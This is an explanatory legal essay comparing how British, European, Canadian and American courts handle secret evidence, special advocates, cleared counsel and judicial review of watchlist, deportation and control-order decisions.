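Saad bin Khalid's summary was the vague type, since it did not name the organisation. Under *Kashem*, a traveller should normally receive the detailed version, but officials can give only the vague one if the detail is classified and judges agree that they can't safely release more. Under *AF*, the vague version cannot support a control order if the case depends on the secret material behind it.

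Disclosed detail helps a person answer the case against them only if it concerns the point in dispute. Two of the detainees in *A* knew that officials suspected them of raising money for terrorists. The open evidence showed large sums passing through one man's bank account and linked the other to fundraising by fraud. But the evidence connecting the money with terrorism was closed, and the Strasbourg judges held that the two men could not effectively answer it. The judges reached the opposite conclusion about five others, whose open cases included details such as meetings with named suspects at particular times and places.

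A short statement of reasons can sometimes be enough. Officials told Tarhuni, the traveller Pillard mentioned in Khalid's case, almost exactly the same thing about Libya as they told the fourth *Kashem* plaintiff about Yemen. Tarhuni's account of his trip helped to get him off the list. A person can describe a trip from start to finish. But he has to account for all of it because he doesn't know which part matters, and he may leave out the one conversation that officials have misunderstood.

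Detailed statements are also the most likely to reveal a source. Lord Brown acknowledged in *AF* that it is sometimes impossible to separate an allegation from the evidence for it, or the evidence from its source. He accepted that security may then have to give way.

### If the secret case looks overwhelming

The British government argued that disclosure was unnecessary if a judge who had read the closed file was sure that nothing the person could say would change the result. Some of the Law Lords had seemed to accept this in an earlier control-order case in 2007, and Lord Phillips still had some sympathy for the argument. A control order needed only reasonable suspicion, and he thought that in some cases the evidence was bound to be so strong that the person could not possibly dispel that suspicion.

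Lord Hoffmann agreed with his colleagues only because he thought Britain was bound by a Strasbourg ruling that he considered wrong. He wrote that lawyers like to tell stories about seemingly unanswerable cases that collapsed, but that most of them know such cases are rare. He also recalled that 17th-century lawyers cited God's questioning of Adam as proof that even an all-knowing judge should hear the accused. But unlike God, a government may lose a great deal by revealing its intelligence.

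The reply came mainly from Lord Justice Sedley, who had dissented in the court below. He wrote that it is "seductively easy" to think a case has no answer after hearing only one side. Most practising lawyers, he said, have called a witness whose evidence seemed perfect and then watched ten minutes of well-informed cross-examination destroy it. Lord Phillips added that suspicion may rest on overwhelming evidence or on a misunderstanding that the suspect could clear up, and that relying on a judge to tell which is not satisfactory. He was also concerned that the suspect, family and friends would feel resentment, and that the public would be asked to take the justice of the result on trust.

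Sedley's argument seems stronger. Hoffmann's confidence that strong cases seldom collapse comes from ordinary trials, in which the accused had a chance to rebut them. In a closed hearing, nobody hears the answer the person would have given to the secret evidence, so nobody can count how often it would have succeeded. The rules for control-order hearings also admitted evidence that an ordinary court would exclude, so ordinary trials may be a poor guide.

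American courts accept a version of the argument that the House of Lords rejected, under the name "harmless error". The Ninth Circuit reasoned in 2012 that notice is "not an end in itself", so a failure to give it does not matter if the agency would have reached the same result anyway. The person complaining has to show that the failure did matter, which is very hard without knowing the missing reasons. In practice the judges read the file and try to imagine how the person would have replied. A traveller who shows that officials broke the two *Kashem* conditions can still lose if the court finds the error harmless, even though those conditions look quite similar to the European minimum.

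### Disclosing the evidence or doing without it

The European rule does not force a government to reveal a secret. It forces a choice, which lawyers call election. For a control order the steps were roughly these:

1. The judge decides which material would harm the public interest if disclosed.
2. The judge asks whether the suspect can answer the case with what remains.
3. If not, the Home Secretary chooses between disclosing more and no longer relying on the material.
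4. The judge decides the case on what is left, and quashes the order if that is not enough.

The choice matters because fairness has very little influence on the first step. Special advocates told the House of Lords that judges deciding routine disclosure disputes did not weigh the harm to security against the harm to justice, and that a document's usefulness to the suspect was no argument for showing it to him. Judges treated disclosure to him as disclosure to the whole world, and they treated information as harmful even if it might only strengthen his suspicion about a source. The vast majority of the government's objections succeeded.

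Election also gives ministers a reason to check whether they need to keep the evidence secret. Baroness Hale observed in the 2007 case that authorities elsewhere, when pushed, had found they could disclose more than they first thought. After *AF*, however, the Home Secretary gave up the orders against all three men instead of disclosing more. In 2010 the Court of Appeal held that judges should quash the orders from the date ministers made them.

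Several judges were unhappy about this consequence of the rule. Lord Hoffmann feared that the rule might destroy control orders, which he thought a significant part of Britain's defences against terrorism. Mr Justice Mitting had required more disclosure in AN's case before the Lords did, but said he did so "with disquiet" because the same problem was likely to arise in many other cases. Lord Hope answered that if a significant number of orders could not survive a fair hearing, the system was unsustainable.

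Ministers had placed only 38 people under control orders by 2009, and seven of them had absconded. The *AF* ruling did not end the use of secret evidence against suspects in Britain. Parliament replaced the orders in 2011 with somewhat milder measures, which still use closed material and special advocates, according to a summary on the legal database Lexploria. It is harder to know how many orders ministers did not seek because they were unwilling to supply a gist, or whether any of the people they would have covered went on to do harm.

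American judges have been much less receptive. The Oregon charity argued that the Treasury should have to either reveal its classified evidence or take the charity off the list. The Ninth Circuit called this overreaching and noted that every federal court to consider the argument had rejected it. Congress has, however, written a limited version of that choice into the law on its special court for deporting alleged terrorists. As a result, American officials who refuse to disclose evidence risk criticism from a judge, but they can usually keep the evidence secret and the listing in place.

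### How far the minimum reaches

The rule in *AF* does not cover everyone harmed by secret evidence. Lord Brown set deportation cases apart, because the right to a fair hearing that the three men relied on does not extend to the expulsion of foreigners. Other European rules fill part of that gap.

In *ZZ v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that a government excluding an EU citizen may withhold only what is strictly necessary, and must always tell the person "the essence" of the grounds. ZZ, a French and Algerian national, lived in Britain with his British wife until 2005, when the government cancelled his right of residence while he was abroad. The tribunal that heard his appeal admitted that he had learned little of the case against him. The Court of Justice distinguished the grounds from the evidence for them, which may need more protection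 because disclosing it can endanger informants or reveal methods. It also held that if a judge finds that security does not prevent disclosure of the grounds and the authorities still refuse, the judge must decide the case on what they have disclosed.

Under that judgment, courts also had to take account of the confidentiality of the evidence when communicating the essence of the reasons, so it was unclear whether security could ever justify withholding the essence entirely. The English Court of Appeal decided in 2014 that it could not.

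The European Court of Human Rights was more flexible in *Muhammad and Muhammad v. Romania* (2020), a case about two Pakistani students whom Romania expelled as a threat to national security. The Romanian courts had told the students which legal provisions applied but not what they had supposedly done, and their lawyers could not see the classified file. The intelligence service, however, had given more detail about the allegations in a press release than the students had received.

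The court found a violation of a separate treaty provision on expulsion, which Britain has not ratified. It held that a list of legal provisions was not minimally adequate. But it described a sliding scale: the less a state discloses, the stronger its other safeguards must be, such as an independent judge who examines the file or a lawyer with access to it. This approach is closer to American balancing than *AF* is, although the court insisted that a state may not destroy the essence of the right.

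The limit of the *AF* rule in Britain became clear in *Home Office v. Tariq* (2011). Kashif Tariq was an immigration officer who lost his security clearance after police arrested his brother and a cousin during an investigation into a plot to blow up transatlantic airliners. Officials feared that someone might pressure him to abuse his position, though they did not accuse him of involvement in the plot. He sued for race and religious discrimination, and the Home Office wanted to defend itself partly with closed material.

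The Supreme Court held, by eight to one, that Tariq had no automatic right to a gist. The majority reasoned that *AF* concerned severe restrictions on liberty, whereas Tariq was an employee seeking compensation, and that an independent tribunal and a special advocate could give him a fair enough hearing. It also reasoned that if the Home Office had to choose between disclosure and giving up its defence, it might have to pay damages for discrimination that never happened. Lord Kerr dissented because he thought the right to know the opposing case was too basic to depend on what was at stake. The European Court of Human Rights dismissed Tariq's complaint in 2018.

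The majority's distinction is understandable, but it requires the least disclosure in the kinds of decisions governments make most often. Few people will ever face anything like a control order, while governments vet, hire, license and pay benefits to very large numbers of people. If an AI system quietly flagged someone as a security risk at work, a British court would probably treat the case like Tariq, and might let the decision stand without the person ever learning the essence of the case against them.

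## Can a security-cleared lawyer stand in for the person?

Judges who let a government hide its case often try to reduce the unfairness by letting a lawyer see the secret material. The UK Supreme Court relied on such a lawyer when it ruled against Tariq, and the Ninth Circuit told American courts in *Kashem* to consider one. Britain and Canada use special advocates, while American courts more often rely on cleared counsel, meaning the person's own lawyer with a security clearance. How much the lawyer can help depends largely on whether they can ask the client questions after reading the file.

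### How a special advocate works

A British case with closed material runs roughly like this:

1. The Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, appoints a security-cleared barrister. The excluded person can ask for a particular one. Officials run a "taint check" to see whether the barrister learned anything in earlier secret cases that might slip out in conversation with the new client.
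2. The advocate reads the open papers and talks freely with the person and the person's ordinary lawyers.
3. The government hands over the closed material. From then on, the advocate needs permission to discuss the case with the person.
4. The advocate argues for moving as much of the material as possible into the open, in full or as a gist, and can ask the government to search for more. This stage can take months.
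5. At the closed hearing, the advocate questions the government's witnesses and disputes what the material proves. The person and the ordinary lawyers stay outside.
6. The judge writes an open judgment and, if necessary, a closed one that the person never sees.

After the third step, the person can still write to the advocate but gets what Lui (2024), in *A limited case for the closed material procedure*, calls "correspondence without any replies". The advocate is barred from replying because a question can give away a secret. If an advocate who has just read the file asks about a trip to Lahore in March 2011, the client learns that officials are interested in the trip and may work out who told them about it.

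An advocate can ask the judge for permission to put a question to the person. Since 2016, an informal arrangement has also let advocates send the question directly to the government's lawyers, who can agree to it without involving the judge. The UK government's *Closed material procedure* (2024) says that officials will always need to security-check these messages. An advocate may therefore have to reveal the planned defence to the other side, although a confidential channel exists for some messages.

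### From *Chahal* to ordinary lawsuits

Special advocates came about because of a deportation case. Britain wanted to send Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh activist, back to India as a threat to national security. He could put his case to an advisory panel, but without a lawyer and without seeing the material against him. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights held that this was not an effective remedy. According to the barristers' chambers QEB, the court mentioned a Canadian procedure for closed material that seemed to provide better control. Parliament responded in 1997 by creating the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, which could hear secret evidence with a special advocate present.

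Commentators usually take the court's remark to refer to hearings before Canada's Security Intelligence Review Committee, an oversight body. If so, Britain copied only part of the model. The committee's cleared lawyers could keep questioning the person after reading the secret file, as long as they did not reveal its contents.

For the next sixteen years, Britain used closed procedures in only a few fields, such as immigration and control orders. Former Guantánamo detainees, including Bisher Al Rawi, sued the British government and its intelligence agencies for damages over their alleged part in the men's mistreatment. The government wanted to defend itself with closed material. In *Al Rawi v Security Service* (2011), the Supreme Court held that judges could not adopt a closed procedure in an ordinary damages claim unless Parliament authorised it. Lord Dyson wrote that a party has a right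 to know the opposing case and the evidence for it, and that trials should be held in public.

The existing alternative was public interest immunity, which removes a sensitive document from the case so that neither side can use it. Ministers complained that this forced them to pay people whose claims they could have defeated. They also argued, with some justice, that it could hurt claimants, because a document proving official misconduct would be excluded too. In 2012, Parliament's joint human rights committee was not persuaded that a significant and growing number of cases needed closed procedures to be tried. Martin Chamberlain, a barrister who had worked as a special advocate, wrote in the Daily Mail that some people in Britain, "like Josef K, have no idea why they have lost their case", a line quoted in the UK Human Rights Blog's *The Special Advocate* (2023).

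Parliament passed the Justice and Security Act in 2013 anyway. It lets the senior civil courts declare that a party to a case may apply to keep national-security material closed.

### What the Ouseley review found

As a concession to critics, the Act required an independent review after five years. Ministers appointed Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired High Court judge who had presided over the immigration commission, almost three years late. The Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022) sets out his findings. His terms of reference covered how the Act was working but not whether Parliament should have passed it.

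Ouseley counted 54 applications for a declaration between June 2013 and June 2018. Many of the cases were claims for damages over British conduct in places such as Libya, Iraq and Somalia, and eleven challenged decisions about passports or travel documents. Northern Ireland supplied more cases than expected, mostly arising from the Troubles. Judges refused very few applications and had never revoked a declaration. Ouseley attributed the low refusal rate to the government's restraint in applying. That may be right, but judges who were too willing to agree could have produced the same figures.

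Overall, he judged the closed procedure favourably. He thought almost all of these cases would have collapsed or settled without it, and that it had helped both sides.

The best example on the claimants' side is the Campaign Against Arms Trade's challenge to the licensing of arms sales to Saudi Arabia. Courts normally presume that officials have acted properly, but closed material overcame that presumption, and the campaigners won in the Court of Appeal. Their barrister was Chamberlain, the 2012 critic. He later wrote that the claim would probably have failed without the closed procedure because immunity would "almost certainly" have kept the material out.

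Lui bases a limited defence of the procedure on such cases. In general, he thinks hearing more evidence does not by itself make up for excluding someone, since the extra evidence may be unreliable and the person has still had no say. But if closed material clearly helps the excluded person and the court could not otherwise consider it, he thinks the objections become much weaker. However, a judge may not know whether the material will help until someone has tested it.

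The record on damages claims is harder to interpret. The government had not defended any of the claims on Ouseley's list to trial, although ministers had wanted the Act partly to make that possible. It tended to settle after the judge had ruled on disclosure but before it had to hand anything over. This suggests that special advocates were winning disclosure rulings and that the government preferred to pay rather than disclose the material. Ouseley warned that the terms were confidential and that nobody could know why each case had settled.

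In these negotiations, the claimant's ordinary lawyers had to advise on an offer without knowing how strong the secret evidence was. The special advocate knew but had no established role in the talks. Ouseley recommended letting advocates attend mediation and make private representations to the government's side. The government refused, saying that mediation dealt mostly with open matters and that people who had read highly classified material should not negotiate in unsecured rooms.

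### Questions only the client can answer

A special advocate may notice that three apparently independent reports repeat the same rumour. But, as the ruling in *A* recognised, advocates depend on the client for facts that only the client knows. The examples in this table are invented:

| Weakness in the secret case | What the advocate can do alone | What the client could add |
|---|---|---|
| Two reports give different dates for a meeting | Point out the contradiction | Proof of being abroad on both dates |
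| An informant is lying out of spite | Ask about payments and the informant's past accuracy | "He is my former business partner, and I sued him" |
| A witness places the client at a training camp | Question how the witness identified him | Hospital records for that week |
| Analysts think "the wedding" is code for an attack | Suggest that it may mean a wedding | The invitation and the photographs |

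The informant with a grudge is a standard example in the British debate, and Lui uses it to show how more evidence can make a decision less accurate. A judge who never sees the informant's report cannot be misled by it. Once the report is in the closed file, the advocate can challenge it in general terms, but the person who knows the fact that would discredit it is excluded from the hearing.

Before seeing the secret evidence, a careful advocate can ask where the client has lived and travelled, who the client's enemies are, and what an analyst might misread. This must help sometimes, but no one can give a complete account of ten years, and people leave out what seems trivial. The gist that the House of Lords required in *AF* partly addresses this problem, because the client learns from it which week to account for.

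The arms-sales case does not show that advocates can overcome this difficulty, because it was about how ministers had made a decision. The relevant facts were in the government's own records, so an advocate needed very little from the campaigners. Watchlist and deportation cases usually depend instead on what the excluded person did. Challenges to secret AI judgments would differ in the same way. An advocate with expert help might find a faulty rule or calculation without asking the client anything. But if the system has merged the client's travel record with a cousin's, the client is most likely to notice.

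### The advocates who stopped taking cases

Thirty-three special advocates made a joint submission to Ouseley in 2021. According to the UK Human Rights Blog, they had between them worked on every case under the 2013 Act. They accepted that some unfairness is built into secret hearings, and complained mainly about the unfairness that better support could remove.

Ouseley agreed with much of this. Of his 20 recommendations, he treated those on money and facilities for special advocates as the most important, especially in Northern Ireland, where they lacked suitable places to read closed material. He also wanted a searchable database of summaries of closed judgments. Without one, an advocate might not know that another judge had already settled the same legal point in secret.

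The government took eighteen months to reply. In October 2023, Angus McCullough, who believed he was the longest-serving special advocate still in the role, announced that he would accept no new appointments. In April 2024, 25 advocates, including 16 King's Counsel (senior barristers), told the Attorney General that they wouldn't either. They made up most of the practising special advocates in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024) explains that they had not abandoned existing clients, and that the pay scale had not changed since 2001.

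The government replied on 29 May 2024. It accepted the database, promised an office in Belfast and more training, and agreed to propose rules letting advocates file written arguments on the closed evidence. It rejected four changes to court rules, including the one on mediation. Ouseley had said taint checks need not be automatic, but the government insisted on one for every appointment. McCullough (2024), in *Washed-up*, called the response underwhelming.

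The refusals didn't stop the system, and some barristers were evidently still willing to accept new work. In July 2025 the Home Secretary banned the protest group Palestine Action as a terrorist organisation, and its co-founder Huda Ammori went to court. The High Court's *Ammori v SSHD* (2025) records that there was no time for a closed procedure before the hearing on 4 July about whether to suspend the ban. Three special advocates took part in the next hearing, less than three weeks later, which Chamberlain decided as a judge (*Ammori v SSHD*, 2025).

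Ammori won in the High Court in February 2026 and lost on appeal in June. Public Law for Everyone's *The High Court’s judgment in the Palestine Action case* (2026) reports that the court found the ban breached the Home Secretary's own policy and the rights to free expression and assembly. The Court of Appeal disagreed on both points, according to Global Sanctions' *UK Court of Appeal says decision to proscribe Palestine Action* (2026). Lawyers could argue most of this in open court, so the case is weak evidence about what special advocates achieve.

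Other British bodies work without special advocates, sometimes because the law does not allow them. In 2026 a tribunal considered whether the government must publicly confirm that it had served Apple with a notice under surveillance law. It excluded campaign groups from one part of the hearing, and both the groups and Apple from another. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) explain that the tribunal's own barrister argued on behalf of whoever was excluded. Closed hearings do not always end in secrecy, since the tribunal had refused to keep Apple's identity secret after an earlier hearing with the same three parts. In June 2026 the High Court in Northern Ireland held that the public inquiry into the 1998 Omagh bombing could not appoint special advocates because, according to Irish Legal News' *NI High Court*, the legislation did not permit it.

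### Canada's version

Canada adopted special advocates after its Supreme Court ruled against a system that lacked them. Under that system, two ministers could sign a security certificate declaring a non-citizen a danger, which led to detention and deportation. A judge reviewed the certificate, partly on secret evidence, with nobody there to oppose the government. In *Charkaoui v. Canada* (2007), the Supreme Court unanimously held that this violated the constitutional guarantee of fundamental justice. It reasoned that a conscientious judge could ask questions but could not replace an advocate who knew the case and wanted to win it. The court pointed to the review committee and Britain's special advocates as less harmful alternatives, and gave Parliament a year to act.

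Canada's Parliament chose a model close to the British one. Once special advocates have seen the secret evidence, they may discuss the case with others only with the judge's permission. Adil Charkaoui's certificate failed in 2009, when ministers withdrew evidence to avoid disclosing it and conceded that the rest was not enough to support the certificate.

Mohamed Harkat, an Algerian refugee whom ministers accused of links to Osama bin Laden's network, then challenged the new law. In *Canada v. Harkat* (2014), the Supreme Court upheld both the law and the certificate against him, but held that a person named in a certificate must always receive a minimum of information about the case. It also told judges to be liberal in letting special advocates communicate, and to refuse only if the minister proves a real, rather than speculative, risk that the communication would disclose something harmful.

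This is better than making the advocate justify each question, and it might save the client with the hospital records. But the most useful questions are still the most likely to be refused. For example, asking "where were you in the first week of March 2011?" would probably reveal exactly what the government wants to hide.

### Giving the person's own lawyer a clearance

Cleared counsel can avoid part of this problem. Lawyers for Guantánamo detainees have read classified evidence in secure offices under protective orders, then gone back to see their clients. They cannot repeat what they have read, but they can use it to decide what to ask. A lawyer who has learned that officials care about one week in March can ask about the whole spring and listen for what the client says about that week, without singling it out. The client may still guess something from the questions, and the government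 has to rely on the lawyer's discretion and fear of punishment.

The person also keeps a lawyer they know, who can use one strategy for the open and closed parts of the case. But the lawyer has to keep the closed evidence secret from the client. If that evidence shows the case is hopeless, the lawyer may have to recommend a deal without being able to explain why. The government also decides who gets a clearance, and few lawyers outside this kind of work have one.

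### The Alien Terrorist Removal Court

The US Congress created the Alien Terrorist Removal Court in 1996 to deport non-citizens on classified evidence. The court had never heard a case when it became a test of these arrangements in 2026. The government has to prove only that the person is more likely than not an "alien terrorist", and the person cannot have evidence excluded on the ground that officials obtained it unlawfully.

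The U.S. Code's *Removal hearing* sets out what the person must be told:

1. The government submits an unclassified summary of the specific evidence.
2. The judge has 15 days to approve it, and does so if it is "sufficient to enable the alien to prepare a defense".
3. If the judge finds it inadequate, the government has 15 days to correct it.
4. If the revised summary also fails, the case ends, unless the judge finds both that the person's continued presence and that the summary itself would probably cause serious and irreparable harm to national security, or death or serious injury.
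5. If the judge makes both findings, the case continues without a summary.

Up to the fourth step, this resembles the European rule that a government must disclose enough or give up. The exception removes much of that protection when the allegations are most serious. It also requires the judge to find, before the person has had a chance to answer, that their presence is dangerous, which is close to what the hearing is supposed to decide.

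A lawful permanent resident who gets no summary receives a "special attorney" instead. This lawyer may read the classified evidence and challenge its truth in a closed session, but may not reveal it to the client or the client's other lawyers, under penalty of 10 to 25 years in prison. An appeals court automatically reviews any removal order and reconsiders the facts for itself. Congress had in effect created a special advocate a year before Britain did.

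On 15 July 2026 the Justice Department applied to remove Nazira Haji Zada, a 47-year-old Afghan and lawful permanent resident living in Texas. The FBI arrested her on 28 July, and she appeared in court in Washington two days later. Beck (2026) reports in *Dispatch* that Chief Judge Joan Ericksen asked the government's lawyer, Hayden O'Byrne, to explain the allegations in plain English. He replied twice, more or less, that the department had determined she was an alien terrorist. When the judge asked a third time, he read out the unclassified summary.

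It alleged that Haji Zada had pledged loyalty to the Islamic State, supported a plot by her son and son-in-law to carry out a mass attack on Election Day in 2024, and tried to indoctrinate her children and move them to territory the group controlled. Both men had already been convicted. The government's court papers were more specific in places. NPR's *Alien Terrorist Removal Court deports legal US resident to Afghanistan* (2026) reports that they alleged the family had sold furniture, computers and two vehicles to pay for the attack, and that she had signed a contract to sell the house. An allegation about selling a car is much easier to answer than one about an undated pledge of loyalty, because the person may be able to produce the buyer and a reason for the sale.

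Her public defenders, Matthew Farley and Mary Petras, wanted to see the classified evidence. One already had a clearance and the other was waiting for one. Ericksen said she intended to follow the practice of criminal courts, which have long experience with classified material. She presumed that the defenders could review the evidence, and would need a "pretty strong reason" to change her mind. She also expected the government to give a separate justification for protecting each item.

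O'Byrne resisted, offering 177 pages of other material and arguing that the statute let the judge consider classified evidence without the defence present. The statute's text partly supports him, since it expressly provides a special attorney only when no summary is possible. Ericksen read the statute as giving cleared counsel a right of access, and told the government to file a written argument.

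The court never ruled on its own constitutionality in this dispute. On 17 August Ericksen set a release hearing for the 27th and said she would hear constitutional challenges separately, after both sides had filed full arguments. Her order in *In re Matter of Nazira Haji Zada* (Alien Terrorist Removal Court, 2026) also shows how little anyone had prepared for a first case. She could not identify any judicial agency with authority to supervise a resident the court released, and it was unclear whether the FBI could hold someone in a criminal jail for civil proceedings.

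On 20 August Haji Zada waived her right to challenge her detention, conceded that she was an alien terrorist and agreed to removal. Ericksen ordered it the same day. The government promised not to use the admission in criminal proceedings, which may have been a strong reason to accept. According to ABC News' *Afghan woman whose case was the first for a long-dormant court* (2026), her lawyers had still been pressing for the evidence, which they said the government had never let them review. They also said that her consent did not endorse the court, and predicted that a judge would strike the court down when asked to.

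Nobody has established whether a permanent resident's cleared lawyer may see the classified evidence when the government does provide a summary, or how much detail a summary needs to let a person "prepare a defense". Congress wrote that standard thirty years ago, and no contested removal hearing has tested it.

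## What can a judge do after seeing only the government's evidence?

A judge thought Nazira Haji Zada's defenders should see the classified evidence. But when people challenge a No Fly listing in an American appeals court, the judges are usually the only people outside the government who read the secret part of the file. Lawyers call this ex parte review, in which a judge examines material that only one side has seen and argued about. What it can achieve depends on what officials put in the file and how wrong they have to be before a judge will overrule them.

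### How the judges decided Khalid's case

When Saad bin Khalid took his listing to the federal appeals court in Washington, the government filed a redacted record in public and gave the rest to the judges under seal. Khalid asked to see the sealed part. Pillard started from a 1986 precedent that sounds hostile to such filings, since it lets judges decide a case on them only "in the most extraordinary circumstances". The government must:

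1. properly claim a legal privilege over the material;
2. demonstrate compelling national security concerns;
3. disclose, before the judges look, as much as it can without defeating the privilege.

The court had relied on secret evidence in earlier aviation cases and did so again here. These conditions guard against careless claims of secrecy. But the third condition sets no minimum, so the government can meet it with a very vague summary if the judges agree that disclosing more would do harm. The judges agreed in Khalid's case and refused him the rest of the record.

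They then asked whether "substantial evidence" supported the order, which requires only relevant evidence that a reasonable person might accept as proof. The watchlist standard itself was just reasonable suspicion. The judges therefore had to decide only whether a reasonable official could have suspected Khalid, not whether they suspected him themselves or whether he was dangerous. Pillard added that review of the facts is "highly deferential" in national security cases because courts have limited competence there.

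That official, the TSA Administrator, had largely followed the Threat Screening Center's recommendation. Pillard saw nothing wrong with that, since an agency can be expected to respect the views of another that knows more about the subject. So the court relied on the Administrator, who relied on the Center, which had started from some other agency's nomination. Each had a sensible reason to trust the one before, and a chain that began with an AI system's output could work the same way. But none of them had heard Khalid answer a specific accusation.

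Pillard took the words "highly deferential" from an earlier D.C. Circuit ruling, *Julienne Eden Busic v. Transportation Security Administration* (2023). In 1976 Busic and several others hijacked an airliner and diverted it to Paris. A bomb that one of them had left in Grand Central Station killed a police officer. Busic was paroled after thirteen years and flew freely for two decades, until an airline turned her away in 2009. She argued that one act nearly fifty years ago did not make her a threat today. The judges disagreed, and anyone can assess whether they were right, because the hijacking, the conviction and her own admissions are public. Busic accepted the facts and disputed what to infer from them, whereas in Khalid's case the judges deferred on facts that he disputed and could not see.

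### Mistakes that show up in the file, and mistakes that don't

Judges who read a sealed file carefully can find some kinds of error. They can notice that officials have classified harmless material, or that a report flatly contradicts the Administrator's findings, which is enough to overturn an order. They can also look for improper motives. Khalid objected that the listing standards let officials consider race, ethnicity and religion. The Administrator agreed that it would be improper to list him as "a young Muslim male with Pakistani roots" and denied having done so. Pillard wrote that the sealed record confirmed that TSA had acted on permissible factors. Her assurance has some value because Khalid could not have checked this himself, but it covers only the reasons recorded in the file.

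Other errors leave the file looking sound. An informant's invented story can be detailed and consistent. If an analyst has confused two men with similar names, the file may describe someone who really is dangerous. If an official ticks the wrong box on a form, as an FBI agent did in Rahinah Ibrahim's case, the entry looks like any other. Khalid's guess that his estranged mother was the source could at least have led the judges to read any statements from her with the quarrel in mind.

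A rough formula separates the two difficulties. Let *v* be the share of mistaken listings that a judge could recognize as mistaken from the file alone, and *d* the chance that a judge who could recognize the mistake would overturn the listing. Review corrects *v* × *d* of the mistakes that reach it. Nobody knows either number, but if *v* were a quarter and *d* a half, seven in eight mistaken listings would survive review. Telling people more about the case against them raises *v*, because their answers expose mistakes that a judge could not find in the file. A stricter standard of review raises *d*. Khalid was told little about the case, and the standard of review was lenient.

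### Separate courts for the two lists

Khalid had challenged both his No Fly listing and his place on the wider watchlist in one lawsuit. An aviation statute gives appeals courts exclusive power over the TSA Administrator's orders, so the No Fly claim went to the appeals court. The watchlist claim stayed in the district court because the Center alone controls that list.

The wider listing matters separately. Khalid's lawsuit blamed it for searches and long interviews at the border and for delays to the visa application he had filed for his wife in August 2019. The appeals court accepted that searches at land borders and the visa delay were real injuries. But on 14 April 2026, the day it ruled on the No Fly List, it also threw out the watchlist claim. Henderson (2026), in *Saad Bin Khalid v. Todd Blanche*, reasoned as follows:

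1. Nobody can be on the No Fly List without being on the watchlist.
2. If the district court ordered the Center to take Khalid off the watchlist, he would automatically come off the No Fly List.
3. That would set aside the Administrator's order, which only an appeals court may do.
4. A court that cannot grant the remedy cannot hear the claim.

Khalid had to get off the No Fly List in the appeals court before he could challenge his watchlist entry in the district court. Judge Henderson called this "an ordering problem". Her appeals court had just refused to take him off the No Fly List.

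Pillard, who wrote the No Fly ruling against him, dissented from this one. She argued that a district court's order would bind the Center and not TSA. It would leave the Administrator's order with no practical effect, but the same happens whenever the Center itself removes someone from the list, and nobody thinks that intrudes on the appeals court's jurisdiction. In her view, the majority took more power from the district court than the statute gave the appeals court, leaving neither able to review the Center's decision.

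She also explained why the No Fly ruling was no substitute. The Administrator sees what the traveller submits and what the Center relies on to support the listing. Nothing showed that the Center routinely hands over its whole file. The Center has "a distinct and larger body of evidence", some of which might undermine the Administrator's conclusions. Her own ruling has the same serious weakness, though the statute had confined her to the record before TSA. A judge who reads all of that record will still miss a report that clears the traveller if the Center never passed it on.

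Both judges thought Khalid could still challenge his listing. The Center reviews the listings of US persons twice a year, and each new decision supersedes the Administrator's order. Pillard concluded that Khalid could immediately sue the Center in the district court over both lists, as long as he did not go back to DHS TRIP and obtain another order from the Administrator. Henderson agreed that he could bring a new watchlist challenge, but would not consider whether a later review already allowed his existing one to proceed. Khalid had filed his amended complaint in that case twenty days after the Administrator's order. Travellers have an odd incentive to avoid the redress programme, even though they must use it to get the government's reasons, because the order it produces can temporarily prevent them from suing in the district court.

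Khalid had been in court since 2021, and no judge had yet ruled on whether the Center was right to list him. *D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals keeps U.S. citizen on “no-fly” list* (2026), from Papers, Please!, described the pair of rulings as denying him any meaningful review, which goes a little too far given the route Pillard described. Other courts have divided these cases differently. The Seventh Circuit let Halil Demir challenge his alleged Selectee listing in a district court, and the Fourth Circuit let Saadiq Long, an Air Force veteran, proceed with a suit about both lists, according to *Good News*, a statement from CAIR, which represents him.

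### Requiring proof of at least one reason

European judges have sometimes demanded much more. In October 2001, at the request of the United States, a UN committee put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people linked to al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets. Kadi won his first case in 2008. The European Commission then sent him the UN committee's summary of reasons, considered his reply and kept him on the list. He sued again, and in 2013 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled for him in *Kadi II*.

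The judges held that a listing needs "a sufficiently solid factual basis". At least one of the reasons for it must be specific, supported by evidence and sufficient by itself to justify the listing, so a reason that would be convincing if true is not enough. The authority has to prove this, since the listed person cannot be expected to prove a negative. The court can ask for any evidence it needs, and the authority cannot withhold evidence from the judges because it is secret. If the authority does not produce the evidence, the judges decide on the evidence they have and disregard any reason they cannot confirm.

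The UN summary gave five reasons:

| Allegation | Kadi's answer | Why it could not support the listing |
|---|---|---|
| He helped found and direct a charity with links to al-Qaeda | It did relief work and had closed by 1998 at the latest | Nobody produced evidence of the links |
| In 1992 he hired an associate of Osama bin Laden to run its European offices | A colleague recommended the man for refugee work, and he had no grounds for suspicion then | It might have been enough in 2002, but was too old by 2008 |
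| A militant leader said in 1995 that the charity backed fighters in Bosnia | He did not know the man, and the charity gave no such support | Nobody could check the statement |
| Plotters might have met at a Bosnian bank in which he held shares | The investment was commercial, and auditors had reported no terrorist funding | Nobody produced evidence of the meetings |
| His Albanian firms passed money to extremists | The allegation was too vague | It named no firm, date or recipient |

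Khalid's unclassified summary was about as vague as the fifth allegation, so it would probably have failed under *Kadi II* without any review of the evidence behind it.

Still, the Commission had no secret file to show the judges, because the UN committee had given it only the summary. This made the case an easier test than Khalid's, in which the judges had a sealed record and found it adequate. The Court of Justice added that when such a file exists and really must stay secret, judges should consider giving the person a summary, and must ask whether the person's inability to comment makes the secret evidence less convincing. A report may deserve less weight if nobody has had the chance to contradict it than if the person has tried to answer it and failed.

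### Trusting the judge to do the checking

In the dispute that led to *Regner v. the Czech Republic* (European Court of Human Rights, 2017), the Czech Republic relied entirely on its judges to review the secret evidence. The National Security Authority had withdrawn a senior defence ministry official's security clearance in September 2006. He and his lawyer could not see the intelligence report behind the decision, although it had the lowest level of classification, and nobody told him the reasons. The Czech courts could read everything, order disclosure and overturn the decision. They could also look for problems he had not raised, which some courts cannot do.

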